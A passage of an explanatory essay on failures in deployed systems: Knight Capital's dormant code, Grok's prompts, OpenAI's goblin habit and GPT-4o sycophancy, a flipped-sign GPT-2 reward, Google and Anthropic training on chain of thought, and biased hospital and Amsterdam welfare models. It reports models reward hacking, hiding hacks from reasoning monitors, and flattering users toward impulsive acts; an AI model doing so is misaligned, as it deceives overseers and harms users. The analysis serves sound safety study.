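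In July 2012 Knight installed new code in the same program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (an on/off setting attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

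The scheme opened on August 1. Seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades involving 397 million shares. Staff trying to stop it removed the new code from the seven good servers, which made things worse because Power Peg then started on those servers too.

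Knight had also missed a warning. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, roughly an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

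Knight and xAI had each left something in a live system that they no longer wanted, and an update made for another purpose switched it on. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, each system had a dormant fault. Knight's was easier to find in advance because the old code was broken. A test that sent Power Peg one order and waited for it to stop would have exposed the problem. Grok's old instructions weren't broken in that way, and a test with friendly posts might have produced friendly replies. xAI would have had to test them on threads like the ones that caused the trouble, which it did only afterwards.

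The SEC also criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. A similar rule would have helped xAI on the morning of July 8. Taking a chatbot offline costs much less than halting a broker's trading, and engineers can look for the cause just as well while it is off.

The old instructions still had effects after they were deleted. Later in July, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It has none, so it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and sometimes gave that name as its answer. xAI responded by changing the system prompt again, as Willison recorded.

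## Rewards that trained the wrong behaviour: OpenAI's goblins and Google's misplaced penalty

xAI could remove Grok's old instructions by deleting some text. A bad reward is harder to remove, because training has already built its effects into the model, and changing the reward afterwards only helps the next one. It can also take months for anyone to notice that something is wrong, as OpenAI found when its models developed a fondness for goblins.

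Developers apply reward signals in a stage of training called reinforcement learning, and each signal scores an answer as a whole. Suppose two answers explain a programming error equally well, but one calls it "a little goblin" and scores 0.8, while the plain one scores 0.7 (invented numbers). Training makes the whole first answer more likely, including the word "goblin". A single case wouldn't matter, because accidental differences mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. But if a word keeps appearing in the higher-scoring answers, the model learns to use it habitually.

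### The goblin audit

The first clear sign came in November 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look especially alarming at the time, because a single mention in an answer was harmless and no test score had dropped.

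A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and a second investigation traced the creatures to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who should puncture pretension with playful language and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

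To compare Nerdy with everything else, divide each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response in the other settings.

That number doesn't prove that the reward was at fault. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some whimsy without any special training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games. So OpenAI also looked at outputs from training. With help from Codex, the company's coding agent, staff compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, which removes most of the effect of the subject. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the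 datasets in the audit.

A reward unaffected by mentions of creatures should have scored answers containing them higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how large the bonus was, so the strength of the incentive is unknown. It may have been small, because even a slight advantage can add up over the many answers a model writes in training.

In Reason's terms this was a mistake rather than a slip, because the reward code worked, as far as anyone has reported. Its designers wanted playful answers to score well, and playful answers did. But playfulness is hard to measure, so the reward measured something else, and mentioning a goblin could raise the score.

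### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

A habit can stay heavily concentrated in one setting while it spreads to all the others. Suppose the share of answers containing creature words rises from 1% to 5% for Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.1% for the rest. Both rates have risen fivefold, so Nerdy answers are still 50 times as likely to contain them.

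The goblin habit spreads because the same model answers in every setting. A personality prompt is just text at the start of the conversation, and training under that prompt changes weights that the model also uses without it. The model could learn to mention goblins only in nerdy conversations, but it is unlikely to do so unless another part of training penalises mentioning them elsewhere.

OpenAI also described a feedback loop with five steps:

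1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Engineers reuse some of those answers in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example texts.
5. The model becomes even more comfortable with the word.

The fourth step matters most for anyone trying to fix the problem. Once the goblins are in the example texts, a model can pick them up by imitation, and removing the reward no longer stops them. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and then raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

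OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters, he got something that looked more like a goblin. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside Nerdy. This happened without a personality prompt encouraging it, which is good evidence that the habit had become part of the models' default style.

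As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to the instructions for Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line, which bans mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". This hides the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command that removes the ban for users who want the creatures back.

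People designed the reward and chose to reuse the model's own answers as training data without checking them for tics. Nobody decided that a habit rewarded under one prompt should appear under others, but OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will stay where the reward applied. Developers therefore have to look for this kind of spread, and OpenAI started looking late.

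### Flattery that users liked

A year earlier, a similar mistake had made ChatGPT potentially harmful to users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised that this could endanger users' mental health, especially since many had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it didn't report harm to any particular person.

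The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even if the main reward keeps working. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model writes one honest answer and one flattering answer. The new total reward is 60% main reward and 40% thumbs reward.

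| | Main reward | Thumbs reward | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The main reward still puts honesty first. On the new total the flattering answer wins, so training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the thumbs reward was probably not the only cause. The update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the combination may have caused the flattery. In some cases a user's stored memories made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory increases it in general.

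Three kinds of check could have stopped the release. The first was OpenAI's evaluations, whose results generally looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines discourage it and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to collect thumbs-ups should do well on them. The test couldn't have exposed the mistake in the reward because it repeated that mistake.

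In the last check before launch, experienced staff talked to the model, as they do with each new one, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good metrics than to this vague unease and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had noticed a problem that the metrics missed, which was the purpose of having them, though OpenAI's choice is easy to sympathise with because a company that stopped every launch over a feeling would release few models.

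By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

The problem was already well known. Years earlier, OpenAI had trained an agent on a boat-racing video game, and it scored 20% higher than human players on average without finishing the race. OpenAI attributed this to using "imperfect but easily measured proxies". A thumbs-up is also easy to measure, but it only shows whether somebody liked an answer at that moment.

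### A flipped sign in 2019

A reward can also go wrong through a slip in the code. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a mistake and a slip from the same project. The researchers were training GPT-2, a language model tiny by current standards, to write text that people preferred. Paid labellers picked the best of four samples at a time, and the reward came from their choices.

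The mistake was in the instructions for a summarising task, which told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Labellers wanted to work quickly, and copied sentences are quick to check, so they picked summaries that copied. The model learned to copy too. In its summaries of news articles, 2.5% of the sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in summaries written by people. Copying did make the summaries accurate, and the researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries to be accurate after the training, against 6 of 30 before. But the labellers liked copying so much that they preferred the first three sentences of an article to a summary written by a person, which the researchers thought was the wrong choice.

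The slip came in a different task, in which the model had to continue a text in a positive tone. Training for this used a score with two parts:

score = reward − β × drift

Drift (technically, KL divergence) measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original GPT-2, and the number β sets how much drift counts. Without the penalty, the model might produce strings of words that earn a high reward but aren't readable English.

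One day a programmer reorganised some code and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced nonsense. If the whole score changes sign, it becomes −reward + β × drift, which pays the model for moving away from English. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The post doesn't spell out the arithmetic, but the two reversals seem to have cancelled out for that part of the score:

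score = −reward − β × drift

The model still had to write natural English, but it now scored highest for the text that labellers would rate lowest. The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Four years earlier, Yampolskiy had imagined a flipped sign in a cancer-curing system, which would have been much more dangerous.

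The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. Labellers presumably saw the samples getting worse but kept rating them as instructed, since they had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they see a problem.

Anyone who read a few samples would have known that something was badly wrong, but a mistake in the reward code is much harder to find when it makes the model look better behaved.

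### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have other models check it for problems such as reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might see that the tests check only three inputs and write a program that only returns those three answers. There is usually a human error behind a hack too. In this case, somebody wrote tests that a useless program could pass. Models are often surprisingly open about hacking in their reasoning, and OpenAI has found some writing "Let's hack" before they do it.

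OpenAI has also found that strongly penalising a model for writing such things in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent and keep misbehaving.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program that passes the tests earns 1 point. The model can pass honestly 40% of the time, and it can always pass by hacking. If its reasoning mentions the hack, it loses 0.8 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 points on average and an openly planned hack earns 0.2, so the penalty seems to work. But a hack that the reasoning doesn't mention earns the full point. Sooner or later the model will leave the plan out by chance, and training will make that kind of answer more frequent, even without any intent to deceive.

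Google set up these conditions by accident. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, the company described a small training run in which a penalty for hacking reached the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

| What Google measured | Change over the run |
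|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Signs of hacking in the model's solutions became more common, but a team that looked only at the first row would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

If we assume that the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, the three figures together imply 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, roughly fourfold, while those it did mention would fall from about 89 to 80, or only 10%. Hacking-related terms fell by 61%, so counting them was a poor way to count hacks. The difference may be because a model can use several such terms in planning one hack, or use them while considering a hack that it never carries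 out.

The best evidence that the penalty caused the decline in hacking-related language is a comparable run done after Google excluded the model's reasoning from scoring. Such language stayed roughly constant throughout that run. If it normally declined as training went on, it should have declined there too.

That comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, because hacking often increases during this kind of training anyway, as the model gets better at finding whatever scores well. The model left 11.2% of its hacks out of its reasoning at the beginning and just over a third at the end, so the reasoning became worse evidence of hacking but still had some value. This was also a single small run, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a production model.

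Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Google had the right policy, but a fault in the training set-up led to the penalty being applied anyway, so the error was a slip. Penalising the reasoning on purpose would have been a mistake, though the model's training would have been the same.

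### Similar faults at Anthropic

Anthropic had already disclosed a similar fault in one of its most capable models, Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, reports that a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. (An episode is one attempt at a training task.) The error was confined to operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It had also affected two earlier models that Anthropic had released to the public, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

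This was less direct than Google's penalty, since Anthropic doesn't describe deducting points for talk of hacking. But some of the scoring came from preference models, which are trained to predict which output people would prefer. A preference model that can see the reasoning may give a lower score when the reasoning looks bad.

Anthropic doesn't know whether any of this changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but one of its tests is partly reassuring. When researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model did just as well, so it wasn't hiding information in the exact wording. However, this test wouldn't detect the problem in Google's run, where the model left things out of its reasoning, because a paraphrase would leave them out too.

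Anthropic also mentions a way old habits can reach new models, much like the fourth step of the goblin loop. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to some that did have an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things unsaid could be passed on this way, and it would be harder to find than the goblin habit because there would be no word to search for in the data.

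The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's process in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It points out that a separate error had already exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in a much smaller number of episodes, mostly near the end of training, and argues that Anthropic should have changed its process then. Redwood suggests that somebody could have read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. This would very likely have caught a fault in 8% of episodes, since the chance that 100 random episodes all miss it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would almost certainly have missed the earlier error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, because 100 examples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one.

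Redwood Research suggests another check that doesn't depend on anyone reading carefully. Engineers could change the reasoning in an episode, leave everything else alone and compute the reward again. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward code must be reading the reasoning. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it admits it is guessing about how Anthropic works internally. It also doubts that these accidents are the main reason Claude's reasoning leaves things out, and notes that Anthropic's case for the model's safety didn't rely much on that reasoning.

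The problem came back in the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the newer models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimates that reasoning leaked into the reward calculations in at least 2.7% of episodes. It is therefore unclear how much had improved since the 8% in April. New controls are meant to bring the figure below 0.1%.

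The same report disclosed a bug in the training data for Mythos 5. Some of the data was supposed to teach the model to flag undesirable behaviour, but the bug led the model to learn some of that behaviour itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists this under the heading "Directly Training On Misaligned Behavior During a Production Training Run". As with the flipped sign of 2019, the model was learning the opposite of what its developers intended, but this time they noticed before training had finished and fixed the bug.

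## Biased data: a hospital risk score and Amsterdam's welfare check

Anthropic could fix the bug in Mythos 5's training data because the data were plainly wrong. A model can also fail when every record in its data is accurate, if its developers chose poorly what to predict or whose records to use.

Hospitals and welfare offices often use models much simpler than Claude or Grok. Such a model takes some facts about a person, called features, and predicts a single value, called the label. It learns to do this from past cases where the label is known. Label bias means that the recorded label differs systematically from what the developers care about. Sample bias means that the past cases differ systematically from the people the operator will use the model on. Adding more records of the same kind won't fix either problem.

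### Predicting spending to find illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates from the late 2010s, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

In 2019 Science published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health*, a study of one widely used product by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues. They had the software's inputs and outputs and knew what it was designed to predict. Outside researchers rarely have all three. The paper doesn't name the maker, but it was Optum, judging by a headline that the AI Incident Database lists alongside The Washington Post's coverage.

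The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software gave every patient a yearly risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records to compare how ill Black and white patients were at the same score.

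At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. Its inputs did not include race. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of medical need.

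Suppose the programme has one place left and two candidates, Adams and Brown. Brown is sicker, but he often goes without treatment because the specialist's clinic is two bus rides away and he can't easily take time off work.

| | Chronic illnesses next year | Actual spending next year | Predicted spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Brown | 5 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Both predictions are exactly right, and the place goes to Adams. A more sophisticated algorithm couldn't improve on these predictions, so it would also select Adams. If the developers had used the number of illnesses as the label, an equally accurate model would have selected Brown.

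In the real data, too, Black patients' care cost less, by an average of $1,801 a year, than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest practical obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, along with discrimination and distrust of doctors. They cite an experiment in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted noticeably more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains that Black patients' costs also came more from emergencies, such as complications of diabetes, so even equal spending didn't mean equal need.

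Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for their data-science students, next to a comment by the computer scientist Matt Kusner and the statistician Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus point out that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper.

### Why the score looked fair

Statisticians call a score calibrated across two groups if people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

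average outcome (score R, Black patients) = average outcome (score R, white patients)

The answer depends on which outcome goes into the equation. Black and white patients with the same score had similar spending. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% they cost $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked only spending would have found little sign of racial bias, but levels of illness at the same score differed widely between the two groups. No score could have satisfied the equation for both outcomes, because Black and white patients with equal spending were not equally ill.

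Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on the programme. They took a white patient just above the 97th percentile and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

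The second figure is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what a repaired score would achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real score would have to predict.

### Changing the label

Choosing to predict spending was a mistake in Reason's sense, though not a foolish one, because the programmes were partly meant to save money and insurers record spending in detail. The rest of the industry made the same choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used products, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. That test could not expose the mistake because it relied on the same proxy. OpenAI's trial of its flattering model had a similar problem because it counted thumbs-ups.

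To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each with a different label. The figures below describe the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
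| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. The new group accounted for about a quarter less spending but 40% more illness, so the choice of label depends on what the programme is for. A hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would do best with the model that predicts spending.

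Doctors had a say in whether many of the patients enrolled, so they could have corrected for the score, but they changed little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, at its actual enrollment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

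Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after their analysis, and the company repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This was a first experiment on existing records, and the company had not yet put a new version into use. But it is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, because little else had changed.

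### Smart Check's training data

Amsterdam had good reason to worry about bias when it began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019. That year the public learned that the Dutch national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021. Unlike the national government, Amsterdam set out to avoid secrecy and a manhunt, according to the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

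Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the project together and published their findings in June 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reprints the main story, and the statistics are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the reporters its models and documents, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote tests that officials ran on the real data, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains. They had to trust the totals they got back, but they saw no sign of tampering.

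When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

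The city took many precautions. Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. Its designers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, which the city wrote for a public list of government algorithms, one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided whether to refuse welfare.

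Smart Check's training data were a weak point. They came from 3,400 past investigations, so they covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of those cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in everyday work.

This difference changes what a score means. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 investigation-worthy cases and 1,000 others, and that a certain combination of features fits 56 of the first group and 44 of the second. The model gives that combination a score of 0.56, which was also Smart Check's threshold for a flag. Now take 10,000 new applicants, 7% of whom are investigation-worthy. The combination fits 5.6% of those 700 people, or about 39, and 4.4% of the other 9,300, or about 409. Of the 448 people with a score of 0.56, fewer than 9% need investigating. (Nobody knows the true rate among applicants,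 so the 7% is only a stand-in.)

A representative sample would have been hard to get, because the city would have had to investigate people at random, including many it had no reason to suspect. Smart Check was meant to reduce that burden.

The data also had label bias. The city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective. Sennay Ghebreab, who runs an AI lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more errors about one ethnic group, the model could learn that the group commits more fraud.

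### Reweighting and the live pilot

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. To measure bias, the city calculated the share of each group that the model had wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

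The city responded by reweighting the training data, so that some records counted for more than others. In a simplified example with invented numbers, 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "investigation-worthy". The developers could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, which gives both groups about 50. They would adjust the remaining applicants in the opposite direction, so that each group still adds up to 100. A model trained on these weighted records is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as signs of error.

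On the test data, this nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city made no attempt to correct other biases, and the model remained just as likely to wrongly flag men. Internal tests also showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed scrutiny, so the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August, the city's register entry to April to July.)

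Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

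Nobody has fully explained the reversal. The low threshold probably accounts for the extra flags, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. But the threshold doesn't explain which groups the errors fell on. Reweighting had balanced the model's errors on applications from 2021 and early 2022, which didn't guarantee that the balance would hold for new applicants.

Some of the reversal may have been chance. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. If half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the women's rate would be 22% higher. But a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women. The gap between Dutch and immigrant applicants is harder to attribute to chance, since Lighthouse Reports calls it substantial.

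In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city couldn't definitely rule out discrimination. His team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

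Smart Check's critics had been right to be wary. A council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates had persuaded the city to drop some features, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the project to end. It argued that checking everyone by algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Still, the live pilot exposed a problem that earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on it within months. In September 2025, the city's register entry still described Smart Check as fairer and more effective than staff, though it also listed the model as out of use.

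### Four measures of fairness

The city's measure of bias was only one of several it could have used. Lighthouse Reports applied four to the original model, before reweighting.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
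| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but harsher on Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The measures give different results because the two groups had different base rates, meaning different shares of people whom the label marked as worth investigating. Lighthouse Reports' figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. Suppose that, in each of two groups, a model catches 80% of the people it should flag and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else (these figures are also invented).

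| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investigation-worthy | 200 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 320 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 16% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 8% | 6% |

Group A contains more innocent people, so the same 10% error rate produces more wrong flags, and it has fewer real cases to balance them. Write p for the base rate, t for the share of real cases that the model catches, and f for the share of other people it wrongly flags:

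share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + tp]

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must also differ, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. Developers could equalise the result by using a different threshold for each group, but t and f would then differ between the groups.

The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether prisoners would reoffend, had different error rates for different races. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant the same risk for everyone. A general proof, which a 2018 paper by Loftus, Russell and colleagues traces to Kleinberg and colleagues and to Chouldechova, settled the dispute by showing that both could be right. When groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect, a score cannot have equal error rates across groups and also mean the same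 risk for everyone.

The proof rules out perfect equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports goes beyond the proof when it compares the problem to whack-a-mole, where reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Amsterdam's reweighted model did show this trade-off. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants narrowed in how often applicants were wrongly flagged but widened in the share of flags that were wrong.

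Some researchers think equalising such rates is the wrong aim. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, use lung cancer screening as an example. Screening has drawbacks, such as needless biopsies, and the recommended threshold is a 2% risk of cancer, at which benefits and drawbacks roughly balance. In their data, 62% of white people were above it, against 74% of Black, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian people. To screen 62% of every group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raise it to about 2.6% for Black people. Some Black patients would then miss a scan likely to help them, and some Asian and Hispanic patients would get one likely to do them more harm than good.

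This is a good argument for screening, where the same person bears the harms and gets the benefits. It applies less well to welfare investigations, because an innocent applicant gains nothing from being investigated, while the city gains from the errors it finds in other applications. It is therefore reasonable to ask how the city spreads the burden. Coots and colleagues' argument also relies on the risk estimates being right, which is why they list label bias as a separate concern. A fairness measure that assumes the labels are correct can't reveal errors in them. If caseworkers had been too quick to label non-Dutch applicants investigation-worthy, the 60% base rate would partly reflect that bias.

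In the doctoral thesis *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing (2026) argues that claims of objectivity in data-driven government hide political choices. Amsterdam was more open than most about its choice of fairness measure. It reasoned that wrongful investigations hurt people, so the burden should fall evenly. But the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had decided what fairness would mean.

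### Are caseworkers any fairer?

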